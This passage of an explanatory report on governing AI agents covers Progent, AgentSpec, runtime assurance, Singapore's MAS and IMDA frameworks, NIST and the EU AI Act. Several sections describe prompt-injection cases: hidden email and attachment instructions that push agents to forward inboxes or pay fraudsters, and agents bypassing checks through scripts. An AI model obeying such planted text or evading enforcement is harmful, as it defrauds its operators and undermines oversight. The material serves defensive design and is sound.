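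One faulty rule protected only the sensitive files that appeared in the model's examples. Another banned all pouring, including onto plants. A traffic rule for fog and rain limited the vehicle's speed only in the fast lane. A person reviewing such rules would need to look for both dangers they miss and useful work they forbid.

### Progent: permissions for one task

AgentSpec's rules stay the same from task to task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead creates a policy for each task, listing the tools the agent may call and the inputs it may give them. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

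A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In one example, a user asks the agent to do the tasks listed in a colleague's email. The first policy lets the agent search only for that email. The colleague wants a summary of recent emails posted to Slack, so the model proposes letting the agent read email and post to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posting to that name. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, which would require permission to send email.

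The hidden text could also mislead the model that writes the policy, so Progent checks that model's changes with a separate program. This program, an SMT solver, tests whether logical conditions can be true together, and Progent uses it to compare the old policy with the new one. Progent applies the new policy automatically if it permits nothing extra, and otherwise requires approval. The agent's permissions therefore cannot grow without approval, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call "monotonic confinement".

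Progent was tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks that NIST also used for its hijacking tests, and on a second collection called ASB. Both tests measured how often a hidden instruction led the agent to do what the attacker wanted.

| Test and agent's model | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
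| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On ASB, most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Handwritten rules reduced the attack success rate on ASB to zero.

For these results, Progent approved every request for more permissions, to imitate a careless user. Refusing every such request gave the best security of the automatic settings. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes were requests for more permissions, so the reviewer had fairly few to consider.

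The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may be harder to fool. The choice of attacks matters more than the age of the models, because NIST's tests on AgentDojo showed that attacks do much better when they are designed for the model they target. If Progent approves every expansion, a determined attacker can target the model that writes the policies. Refusing all expansions prevents this, but the agent then cannot do tasks that turn out to need more access.

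*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write. In the accounts-payable example, if the agent's first policy allows payments of up to $5,000 to any account, paying the fraudster requires no new permission, so nobody is asked to approve it. Progent also accepts permanent policies that no task can override, so the company could use one to forbid payments to accounts that are not on file. The company would still need the rule about changed accounts if the agent can edit the file.

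### Fixed rules and judgements by a model

Persuasive wording in an email cannot change the result of a fixed rule, but such a rule can't assess whether an invoice sounds like the supplier or whether a consultant's bill is plausible. Another language model can assess such things, but it adds more delay, its answers are less predictable, and the fraudster's text may deceive it too.

Shi and colleagues compared Progent with three specialised detectors that look for hidden instructions in what the agent reads. All three did poorly on AgentDojo, missing attacks and raising false alarms. Because the detectors were specialised, the result does not rule out using a strong general model as a judge.

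The two methods can be combined if the model has limited power. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* treats a second model's verdict as one more step on the path, which a deterministic policy can take into account. The company could let a model place a hold on a strange invoice but never lift the hold. If the fraudster gets an invoice past the model, the payment still has to pass the fixed rules. A clerk loses a few minutes when the model holds a legitimate invoice. Progent instead has a model propose permissions and a fixed procedure apply them.

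### Runtime assurance and the Simplex architecture

Runtime assurance, a method from aviation and control engineering, is more demanding than runtime enforcement. A simpler, trusted component monitors an untrusted one and takes over before the system crosses a safety limit.

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller operates the machine in normal conditions. It performs well, but engineers cannot prove that it is always safe, so the design includes a simple controller that performs less well but that they can verify thoroughly. A third component tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe.

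The F-16 fighter's ground-avoidance system uses the same principle, treating the pilot, who may have lost consciousness, as the untrusted component. The system continually predicts whether the aircraft could still clear the terrain by rolling upright and climbing. If the margin is nearly gone and the pilot has not reacted, it flies that manoeuvre itself.

The method needs a trusted fallback, a safe region that instruments can measure, and enough time to switch. Agents meet these conditions to very different degrees.

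| Condition | Accounts-payable agent | Agent repairing a failed software deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted fallback | Leave the invoice for a clerk | Often none, because stopping halfway may leave the service broken |
| Measurable safe region | Partly: accounts and sums are measurable, but an invoice's honesty is not | Hard to define, because the agent may need almost any file |
| Time to switch | Plenty before a payment, perhaps none after it | Varies, and some changes are irreversible |

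The accounts-payable agent comes close because it can fall back on doing nothing, and a bill can usually wait a day. A vehicle in the middle of a junction doesn't have that option. One of the driving rules that o1 wrote for AgentSpec made the vehicle stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, which could itself cause a crash.

AgentSpec's handwritten collision rule looks more like runtime assurance, because it checks a measurable distance and acts before a collision. When the vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres, the rule sets minimum distances for following, yielding and overtaking. But it only changes the settings of the software already planning the route, and no separate, verified controller takes over. If the fault is in that software, the new settings may not help.

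Calling an ordinary rule checker "runtime assurance" claims too much. Engineers who use the term for an aircraft can show that it will stay safe from any state in which the fallback might take over, but nobody has defined those states for most agents.

### Singapore's safeguards for finance

Finance suits runtime enforcement because many financial actions are structured and already have limits. On 3 July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published the white paper Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), developed with financial institutions and technology companies. It covers agents that act on their own. Their possible uses include initiating payments, submitting trading orders and approving credit applications, according to Fintech News Singapore.

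SAFR puts a checkpoint between every decision an agent makes and its execution. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), no action should proceed until the agent has declared it and the system has authorised and assessed it. The framework also covers when a person must review an action, and which records an institution keeps so that it can investigate and correct unintended outcomes.

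The accounts-payable agent's declaration would include the account, the amount and the invoice. The checkpoint would compare these with the agent's mandate, which is what the company has authorised it to do. The checkpoint would stop the fraud only if the mandate restricted the account as well as the amount.

According to Charltons Quantum's *MAS and Industry Publish SAFR White Paper Setting Runtime Safeguards* (2026), checks are automatic because agents increasingly work too fast for people to intervene in practice. An institution that sent most actions to a person would lose that speed, so the automatic assessment has to settle nearly all of them.

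SAFR is a proposal, and Baker McKenzie stresses that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of supervisory expectations. On 7 October, MAS issued separate guidelines on managing AI risk, which set out supervisory expectations for every kind of AI and start to take effect in October 2027. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents.

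By 9 October, MAS had released a working example of SAFR as open-source software, according to *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026). Developers can now try out the checkpoint and look for ways around it.

MAS announced a further phase on 19 November. Financial institutions will use a "know your agent" protocol to identify an agent, whom it represents and what it may do. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* also reports plans for a sandbox, a supervised trial in which agents will manage companies' cash and make payments using digital money. In the cash-management trial, companies will set their agents' mandates and banks will decide the terms on which they accept each instruction, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*.

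If the accounts-payable agent's bank did the same, it would add a second check that the agent's owner could not misconfigure. But the bank would not know that the account number came from a stranger's email unless the company told it.

### Missing rules and unseen actions

A rule covers only what its author foresaw, so it matters whether a system allows or blocks actions that no rule covers. AgentSpec lets an action proceed unless a rule interrupts it, so a missing rule can let a harmful action through, whereas Progent blocks whatever its policy does not allow, so a missing rule stops legitimate work and users soon report the problem. Blocking by default is safer for payments but much less practical for an agent that investigates software failures.

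Actions can also bypass the check. If the accounts-payable agent could run code, it might write a script that contacts the payment service directly. Even if the enforcement component detects the agent starting the script, it may treat the script as one action and miss the payment inside. To prevent this, the company can restrict the agent's environment as well as the agent, by running such code without a connection to the payment service and having that service accept requests only from the enforcement component.

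Progent also does not deal with attacks that change only what the agent writes, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. A hijacked agent might tell a clerk that the supplier has confirmed the new account by phone. The clerk then releases the payment, although the agent has made no forbidden tool call. The company should therefore accept a confirmation only from the employee who phoned the supplier, entered in a system that the agent cannot write to.

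### Approval fatigue

Many of these designs send difficult cases to a person. People who receive too many requests may start approving them without proper attention, a problem called approval fatigue. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* warns that a hurried reviewer with a lot of context to read may approve actions without really checking them, though it offers no measurements.

AgentSpec's test with risky code gives some idea of the workload. Wang and colleagues examined the 333 programs that the rules had flagged and released 58 as harmless, so about one hold in six was unnecessary. The test was made up of risky requests, and ordinary work contains far fewer real dangers, so a much higher proportion of holds would be false alarms. If one invoice in 1,000 were fraudulent, and a rule held every fraudulent invoice and 2% of the genuine ones, the clerk checking them would see about 20 genuine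 invoices for every fraudulent one and would learn to expect held invoices to be genuine.

Progent's figure of 6% is a share of policy changes, not of tasks. An agent that handles 200 invoices a day, with five policy changes for each, would generate 60 approval requests a day. The perfect result with human review came from an experiment, and a clerk with other work may read later requests less closely than the first ones.

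The company can reduce the number of approvals by choosing rules that rarely apply. Suppliers seldom change banks, so holding only payments to changed accounts would require few approvals. The company can also make careless approval harder by telling the clerk that the account is new and asking for the name of the person at the supplier who confirmed the number.

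## Governance across an agent's lifecycle

A rule that holds payments to changed bank accounts protects a company only while it still fits what the agent can do. Someone has to approve the rule, test it and notice when a new tool lets the agent bypass it. Lifecycle governance assigns these duties at every stage of the agent's lifecycle.

### Decisions, owners and records

For the accounts-payable agent, the company could divide the work like this:

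| Stage | Decision | Who decides | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal and risk assessment | Does this job need an agent, and is it worth the risk? | Finance director | Purpose, owner, threats and risk scores |
| Design | Which tools, data and limits does the agent get? | Product team, with security staff | Each permission and the reason for it |
| Testing | Do the agent and its controls work? | Testers who did not build it | Test cases, results and known failures |
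| Approval | Is the residual risk acceptable? | Finance director | Approval of one version, with conditions and an expiry date |
| Staged release | Can the agent take on more suppliers or larger sums? | The agent's owner | Criteria for each step, and the results |
| Monitoring | Is the agent behaving as expected? | The agent's owner, though on-call staff can stop it | Logs, alerts and responses |
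| Change | Does this change need a new assessment? | Security lead, or the finance director for major changes | Old and new versions, reasons and test results |
| Retirement | Should the agent stop, and who takes over its work? | The agent's owner | Proof that its access has ended, and archived logs |

A small company can give one person several of these roles. But the developers who built the agent and the manager who wants faster payments both have a reason to approve it, so neither should make the final decision alone. Companies should also record rejected proposals, because another department may suggest the same agent a year later.

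### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore's government announced its framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. According to the digital ministry (MDDI) in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the framework is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. Compliance is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

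The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organised its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* around four areas, and the current version (2026) keeps all four.

The first area is assessing and limiting risk before deployment. An organisation considers how bad a mistake would be, which depends on factors such as whether the agent can access sensitive data, whether it can change records or only read them, and whether its actions can be undone. It also considers the likelihood of a mistake, which rises with the agent's autonomy, the complexity of its tasks and its exposure to outside content. If a fixed workflow would do the job better, the organisation should use one. Otherwise it limits the agent's tools, gives it a set procedure where possible, and prepares a way to take it offline. IMDA prefers enforcing limits in software to writing them as instructions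 in a prompt.

The second area is human accountability. IMDA suggests how to divide duties among four groups. Senior leaders set the permitted uses, product teams build, test and monitor the agent, cybersecurity teams define basic protections and try to break them, and users follow the rules and report problems. A person should approve high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. IMDA gives payments as an example of an irreversible action, but it also describes having a person approve only payments above a set amount. The company therefore can't tell from the framework whether a $4,800 payment needs approval.

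Technical controls are the third area. Before release, testers check whether the agent completes its tasks, follows company policy, copes with errors, and calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order. They repeat the tests because the agent may behave differently on the same input. They also examine the whole workflow as well as the final output. The organisation then releases the agent gradually, starting with experienced users, safer tools or less important systems. It also decides in advance how to respond to each kind of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one should halt the agent until a person has looked at it.

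The fourth area is user responsibility. Users should know what the agent can do, what data it uses and whom to contact when it fails. Employees who work with agents also need training, partly to preserve their skills. A clerk who has not matched an invoice to an order for a year may struggle to spot a false invoice or to take over if the agent breaks down.

### What the May update and its case studies added

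IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and revised it on 5 June. The new risk factors include system complexity and reliance on outside suppliers. In a new section on multi-agent systems, IMDA warns that agents' goals may conflict, as when one offers refunds to settle complaints and another blocks them to protect revenue. IMDA also suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, to detect careless approval.

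The most important addition for lifecycle governance is a procedure for managing changes. An organisation lists the events that trigger a review, such as a new model, a modified tool, a change in the business, worse performance or a new legal requirement. It then matches the depth of each review to the risk. Rewording a prompt may need only a light check, a new model or greater autonomy may need a full review, and a change that affects high-stakes decisions may require a new risk assessment immediately.

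Companies in the case studies have applied parts of the framework. Dayos, an automation company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. The company scored each type of request on the severity of a mistake, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem but an engineer must approve the solution. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

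Dayos puts access requests in the lowest tier because it can reverse them. However, withdrawing access doesn't undo the disclosure of a confidential file that someone has already read. Whether an action is reversible depends on its consequences as well as on the setting that the agent changed.

GovTech released two coding assistants in stages to give itself time to build controls. In October 2025 it gave them to its own employees, who could use them only on lower-risk systems and could not connect them to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. During this first phase it set up central logging and a way to connect approved tools, and tested its safeguards by attacking them. The second phase extends the assistants to developers in other government agencies and later to contractors.

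Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, uses an agent for its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total transfer. Bank details stay in protected hardware, and the agent sees only reference codes for employees. The accounts-payable company could copy this design by having its payment tool accept a supplier number instead of a bank account number. The tool would look up the account itself, so the agent could not pass on an account number from an email.

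All three organisations describe their own systems, and none reports how often the agent made mistakes or how much harm the controls prevented. Dayos does report that replacing its old ticketing system saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The cases are useful designs to copy but weak evidence that the framework makes agents safer.

### Applying the NIST and ISO documents

The four functions of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework are not stages. An organisation performs them throughout a system's life. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents*, an opinion piece, applies them to agents through their identities and permissions:

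| Function | Application to the accounts-payable agent |
|---|---|
| Govern | Name an owner, and approve the agent as carefully as an employee with privileged access |
| Map | Find out which systems the agent actually uses and what its actions set in motion |
| Measure | Rate its autonomy, the breadth of its permissions and the sensitivity of its data |
| Manage | Investigate when it leaves its intended scope, and be able to withdraw its access immediately |

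ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to run a management system for AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections. An article in Help Net Security concludes that a company should register every agent, review it periodically and retire it when nobody needs it. The article also recommends that temporary agents expire automatically and that long-lived agents keep their access only while it is justified. The expiry rule is the article's application of the standard, which was published in 2023 for AI in general and does not include this rule as a requirement for agents.

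An ISO certificate also covers the organisation's management system, not the safety of each agent. A supplier could learn from it that the company has a process for assessing AI risks, but not whether its invoice agent checks bank accounts.

Prakash and colleagues find the NIST framework strong on general risk management but short of detail on how to identify and discover agents, authorise their actions at runtime and audit them. For example, NIST asks organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems and have a safe way to decommission them, but a company with three agents that share a model and a login still has to decide whether to list them as one entry or three. If it lists them as one, it may retire one agent and leave the shared login active for the others.

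### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's duties depend mainly on what a system is for, and most of the lifecycle duties apply only to high-risk uses such as recruitment or assessing people's creditworthiness. The provider, which is the organisation that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, have different duties:

| Period | Main duties for a high-risk system |
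|---|---|
| Before release | The provider manages risks, writes technical documentation, builds in logging and human oversight, and assesses whether the system complies |
| During use | The deployer follows the instructions, assigns competent people to oversee the system, monitors it and keeps its logs for at least six months |
| After release | The provider collects evidence of how the system performs and reports serious incidents |
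| After a substantial modification | The provider assesses compliance again |

These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reports both dates.

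Paying suppliers' invoices is not among the listed uses, so the accounts-payable agent would probably not be high-risk. One of IMDA's case studies, a recruitment system from the software company X0PA, would probably be high-risk if a company used it in the EU. Its agents help rank candidates, although people still make the hiring decisions.

For agents, the hardest part may be deciding what counts as a substantial modification. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A provider could assess a set of possible tools in advance, but an agent that can connect to new tools while it runs may soon go beyond that set. Prakash and colleagues similarly argue that the Act isn't tailored to fast-changing systems of several agents, and that compliance can lag behind what these systems do in practice.

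### Knowing which agent was running

A company has to know about a change before it can reassess it. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, prompts, tools, policies and workflow, and different people may edit each of them. Quessadda-Vial adapts configuration management, a long-established practice in software engineering, to track these components.

In her design, every component has an identity and numbered revisions. Nobody can edit an existing revision, so even a small change produces a new one. A "release baseline" lists the exact revision of every component in an approved system, and each run of the agent links to the revisions it used.

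Suppose the company discovers on Monday that its agent paid a fraudster the previous Thursday. Since then, a developer has reworded the prompt and tightened the payment rule. Someone checking only the current settings would conclude that the agent couldn't have made the payment, but the baseline from Thursday would show which rule was in force.

The design also traces the effects of a change. Software marks the changed component, then whatever depends on it, and continues until no mark changes. Marks can only become more serious, and the number of levels of seriousness is limited, so the procedure always finishes. Quessadda-Vial proves that the result is unique under the model's assumptions. A change to the supplier database could flag the payment rule that relies on it, provided someone recorded the dependency.

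She compared five products for managing and monitoring AI applications. All five kept versions of prompts, but none offered a fixed baseline for the whole configuration as a built-in feature. The comparison favours her own proposal, but the distinction matters because a company that records only its prompts can't tell whether the agent it ran on Thursday had permission to edit supplier records.

Even a full baseline leaves gaps. An agent's memory changes as it works, so the company would need to save the memory used in each run. If a supplier updates a model without changing its name, the records could also show two different models as the same revision. In another of IMDA's case studies, PwC Singapore makes the team that built its report-writing system, rather than its users, responsible for watching for model changes.

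### Finding where a failure began

These records also help an investigator look for a cause earlier in the agent's life. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate ordinary software, for example by clicking and typing. It distinguishes the point where a failure becomes visible from the point where someone introduced the conditions for it.

One lifecycle approach divides an agent's life into creation, deployment, operation and maintenance. During creation, the model acquires its abilities and behavioural tendencies. At deployment, the organisation connects it to tools and grants it permissions. During operation, the agent works under real conditions. Maintenance covers later changes to models, tools and interfaces.

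The company made the fraudulent payment possible at deployment, when it let the agent pay any account. Because the fraud becomes visible during operation, the company might respond by telling the agent to be more suspicious of emails rather than restricting which accounts it can pay. If the company had already restricted payments to accounts on file and a later software update had removed that check, the cause would lie in maintenance. The loss would be the same, but the company would need to test its updates better, not add a permission rule.

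Chen and colleagues present this as a way to organise an investigation, not as a formal causal model, and they don't expect every incident to fit neatly into one class. The fraud fits two stages, because the model's tendency to obey hidden text arose when it was created and the loose permission was set when it was deployed. The company itself can correct the permission, so it should start there.

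### Inventories and retirement

When departments adopt agents separately, an organisation can end up with agents that duplicate work, have no clear owner or keep permissions they no longer need. This uncontrolled spread is called agent sprawl. IMDA recommends issuing and tracking all agent identities through a central system so that the organisation can spot anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs.

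Prakash and colleagues go further in a framework for hospitals. A registry lists an owner for every agent, and every active agent has an expiry date. When an agent is retired, the system automatically revokes its credentials and preserves its decision logs. The framework also includes targets for four levels of maturity. At the second level, at least 80% of agents have a named owner and the median time to revoke credentials is no more than 14 days. At the highest level, the figures are 99% and 48 hours. Even 48 hours seems too long for an agent that can make payments, because it could still send money after being retired.

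They tested the framework only in simulation, with 12,000 runs covering three invented healthcare organisations over six months. In the medium-sized one, revoking credentials took 3.1 days under their framework and 15.5 days under a simplified version of NIST's. But they assumed that their framework would detect 78% to 92% of problems and the NIST version 25% to 50%, and they gave only their own framework automated lifecycle management. The results therefore depend on these assumptions and don't show how real healthcare organisations would perform.

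Even so, organisations using their framework reached the second level in only about a fifth of runs. Progress also depended on sustained effort. According to the abstract, stalled adoption erased about 80% of the benefits, but the reported incident rates suggest a smaller loss. Agents averaged 0.186 incidents each per month when adoption stalled and 0.111 when it continued. If full adoption reduces incidents by 60%, as the paper reports for its standard settings, stalling would lose about 45% of that reduction.

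IMDA says little about retirement beyond removing unneeded identities. For the accounts-payable agent, the owner could follow these steps:

1. Stop sending the agent new invoices, and give unfinished ones to a clerk.
2. Revoke its credentials and any authority it has delegated to other agents.
3. Try to make a payment with the old credentials, to confirm that the payment service refuses them.
4. Cancel scheduled tasks and redirect the agent's mailbox.
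5. Archive its logs and last baseline, delete any memory the company has no reason to keep, and mark the agent as retired in the inventory.

### A higher payment limit and a new tool

Suppose the company wants to raise the agent's payment limit from $5,000 to $20,000 and add a tool that updates supplier records, including addresses, phone numbers and bank accounts. The agent already pays only accounts on file, but the company has not yet adopted the rule that puts payments to changed accounts on hold.

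| Change | Main new danger | Possible loss per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Higher limit only | A dishonest supplier on file sends an inflated invoice | $20,000 |
| New tool only | A stranger persuades the agent to replace a supplier's bank account | $5,000 |
| Both | A stranger does the same and then collects a larger payment | $20,000 |

If different teams approved the limit and the tool, both might miss the danger in the last row. The company should therefore assess and test the changes together.

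Both changes are also easy to overlook. Raising the limit may mean editing one number, with no change to the model or its tools. The new tool adds nothing to the agent's list of capabilities under the ARC framework, because "managing files and data" is already on it. IMDA's distinction between reading and changing data would show that the new tool is different. Under IMDA's procedure, the modified tools would trigger a review, and the greater autonomy would call for a full one. Because payments are hard to reverse, the company should probably treat the two together as a critical change and reassess the risk before either goes live.

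The agent's owner proposes the changes, the security lead classifies them and the finance director decides. Clerks have been reviewing every invoice between $5,000 and $20,000, so their records can inform the decision. If they rejected 12 of 600 last year, the testers can check whether the agent and its controls would have stopped those 12.

The reassessment should also look for controls that the new tool would weaken. Holding payments to changed accounts would help, but releasing them depends on a clerk phoning the supplier. If the agent can also change phone numbers, a fraudster could replace both the account and the number, then answer the clerk's call. The finance director could approve the tool for addresses only and raise the limit to $10,000 for a trial month before allowing $20,000. The approval would apply to a new baseline, and any later change to the tool would need another decision.

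The company can settle in advance who handles other changes:

| Trigger | Immediate response | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A developer rewords the agent's instructions | Run the standard tests | The agent's owner |
| The supplier offers a new model | Keep the old one while testing the new one | Security lead |
| The agent makes unusual payments | On-call staff stop all payments | The agent's owner, after an investigation |
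| The agent's owner leaves | Suspend the agent if nobody takes over | Finance director |
| A new legal duty applies | Compare it with the current controls | Finance director, with legal advice |

### Is periodic review too slow?

The main objection to lifecycle governance is that agents change more often than committees meet. Help Net Security argues that organisations should be able to revoke an agent's permissions in real time instead of reviewing them quarterly. If the accounts-payable agent handles 200 invoices each working day, a change made at a random point in the quarter would affect an average of about 6,500 invoices before the next review.

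Defenders of lifecycle governance reply that it already includes continuous monitoring. NIST treats AI risk management as continuous, and IMDA recommends real-time monitoring and continued testing after release. The reply describes these documents accurately, but a company can still follow them badly by approving an agent once and not reviewing it until a year later.

Monitoring can detect a sudden rise in payments to new accounts, but it may miss a new permission that the agent hasn't used yet. The company should therefore also review changes before they take effect. Software can compare the agent's configuration with the approved baseline each time the agent starts, and block any version that nobody has approved. A developer who adds a tool would then need approval before running the agent with it, rather than at the end of the quarter.

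This check does not work for memory, which may change with every invoice. Nobody could approve each new memory, so the company has to limit what memory can affect. For example, the payment tool could take bank details only from the supplier records, not from the agent's memory.

Periodic reviews still help catch gradual changes. If the time clerks spent on each approval fell gradually from three minutes in January to twenty seconds in December, no single day would have triggered an alert. A reviewer who compared the months could see the decline and ask whether the clerks were still checking the invoices.

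Faster monitoring also requires someone with the authority to act on alerts. If an alert arrives at night and only the finance director can stop the agent, payments may continue until morning. On-call staff should be able to stop payments without approval, and the agent's owner can decide later whether to restart them.

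## From a general principle to a working control

A rule that on-call staff may stop payments at night is specific enough to check. An auditor could ask who was on call last Tuesday and watch them test the stop button. Much published guidance is vaguer, and a company that reads "maintain human oversight" still has to turn the phrase into a similarly specific rule.

The table divides that work into six levels. It traces two principles that many frameworks for agents share through each level, using the accounts-payable agent as the example. Oversight is meaningful here if the reviewer has enough information, time and authority to change the outcome.

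| Level | Least privilege | Meaningful human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The agent gets only the access its task needs | A person can judge and stop what the agent does |
| Control objective (the result to achieve) | Money goes only to known suppliers' accounts | Nobody pays a changed account until a clerk has checked it |
| Named control (an entry in a catalogue) | A least-privilege control | An approval control |
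| Configuration (the actual settings) | The payment program accepts only accounts on file and up to $5,000 per invoice | The program holds the payment until the clerk who phoned the supplier releases it |
| Test | Request 100 payments to unknown accounts; pass only if all 100 fail | Mix 20 false invoices into the queue and count how many the clerks reject |
| Evidence | The rule's version, the test results and the log of refusals | What the clerk saw, whom they phoned and what they decided |

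### Least privilege as a principle and an objective

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. They state the principle as limiting an agent's privileges to the minimum its task requires. They come close to a control objective when they ask organisations to restrict access to the exact resources, operations and periods needed, and to replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete.

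One of their hypothetical cases shows what goes wrong otherwise. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when the agent is first deployed. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every action.

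The agencies do not explain how to work out the minimum access an agent needs. This is easy for one of their examples, a calendar bot, which needs access only to its own user's meetings. It is much harder for an agent that chooses its own steps. NIST asked the public the same question in February but did not answer it.

### Control overlays and the COSAiS project

The next level is a named control. For least privilege, this is AC-6 in NIST's Special Publication (SP) 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls for information systems. Some controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, called organisation-defined parameters, such as how often to scan for weaknesses. NIST also groups controls into baselines, including a moderate baseline for systems where a security failure would do serious harm.

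A control overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular technology or setting. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls with supporting guidance. NIST explains that whoever writes an overlay can select and reword controls, add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves open. Organisations can choose whether to use the overlay.

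NIST began the Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) project with a concept paper in August 2025. Two of its five proposed use cases concern agents. According to DHInsights, the single-agent case covers assistants that act autonomously inside a company, such as coding tools, and the multi-agent case covers agents that coordinate on complex workflows. In October 2026, NIST renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) to comply with the executive order on terminology.

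In January, NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of five planned publications, the last of which covers single agents and groups of agents. NIST intended to issue drafts of the first two, an overview and a volume on predictive AI, by the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June. It plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, was last updated on 20 October and lists only the concept paper and the January outline, so it has no agent overlay for companies to apply.

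The outline does show what an adapted control looks like. Its examples are for predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts when a machine will fail. This is its entry for least privilege:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Control | AC-06, Least Privilege |
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Stage of the AI lifecycle | Continuous |
| Assumption | The organisation may already manage AI access through its general identity system |
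| Change to the requirement | None |
| Values for parameters | None |
| Added discussion | Identify the minimum access for users, services, models and pipelines; consider giving training pipelines, model services and monitoring agents their own identities; restrict service accounts to specific data, model files and computing resources |
| Related attacks | Two entries in NIST's list of attacks on AI |

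The discussion mentions AI agents as one kind of non-human identity, so parts of it would apply here. A company could conclude from it that three agents should not share a login. But the stated purpose is to make the model available only to authorised people, whereas the accounts-payable company needs to protect its money from what the model may do. The entry does not cover limits on actions such as payments.

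Most of the other entries in the outline are similar. NIST adds some discussion to all 11 sample controls but changes none of their requirements, and it suggests a value for a blank in only one, the control on vulnerability scanning. There it suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation must still define.

The sample is small, and NIST asked reviewers whether it had chosen the right level of detail. If the agent volume follows the same pattern, though, a company will get a recognised name for the control and some useful advice, but will still have to write the settings itself.

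### Settings, tests and records for least privilege

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* is a more useful source for an example configuration. Its running example is a fictional complaints system in an Indian state's revenue department, where three agents read complaints, draft responses and carry out the decisions. A scanned attachment contains instructions, invisible to a person, for the agents to issue a refund of 5,000 rupees and close the file.

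The book includes code for handing work from one agent to another. The receiving agent gets only the rights that the handoff requests and the sending agent already holds, a restriction known as attenuation. The drafting agent requests the right to issue a refund for the next agent. The drafting agent lacks that right itself, so the code removes it, and the next agent can update the file's status but cannot issue the refund.

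The code stops the fraud by blocking every refund made this way, including genuine ones, a problem the book doesn't discuss. The drafting agent would make the same request for a genuine refund, and the code would remove the same right. The department would therefore need another way to pay people who are owed money. The hard part of least privilege is choosing the smallest set of permissions that allows legitimate work, and the code only applies a choice that has already been made.

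At the test level, the book recommends four kinds of test before release. For the accounts-payable agent, a positive test would check that it pays a genuine invoice, and a negative test would check that it cannot pay an unknown account. A boundary test would try invoices of $5,000 and $5,001, and an adversarial test would hide an instruction in an email.

Official guidance is less detailed here. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend trying to break the agent in an isolated environment before release, but they don't specify how many attempts to make or what counts as a pass. NIST's separate publication SP 800-53A covers how to assess the catalogue's controls in general. The AI outline adds no test to its entry on least privilege, and under its entry on quality metrics, organisations are expected to deploy only models that meet metrics the organisations define themselves.

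At the evidence level, the book prints the record its code writes for the refund request. The record lists the rights requested, granted and removed. It also shows that the instruction came from retrieved content, that the token lasts 900 seconds, and that the agent may take at most five steps. An auditor could use these fields to reconstruct why no refund went out.

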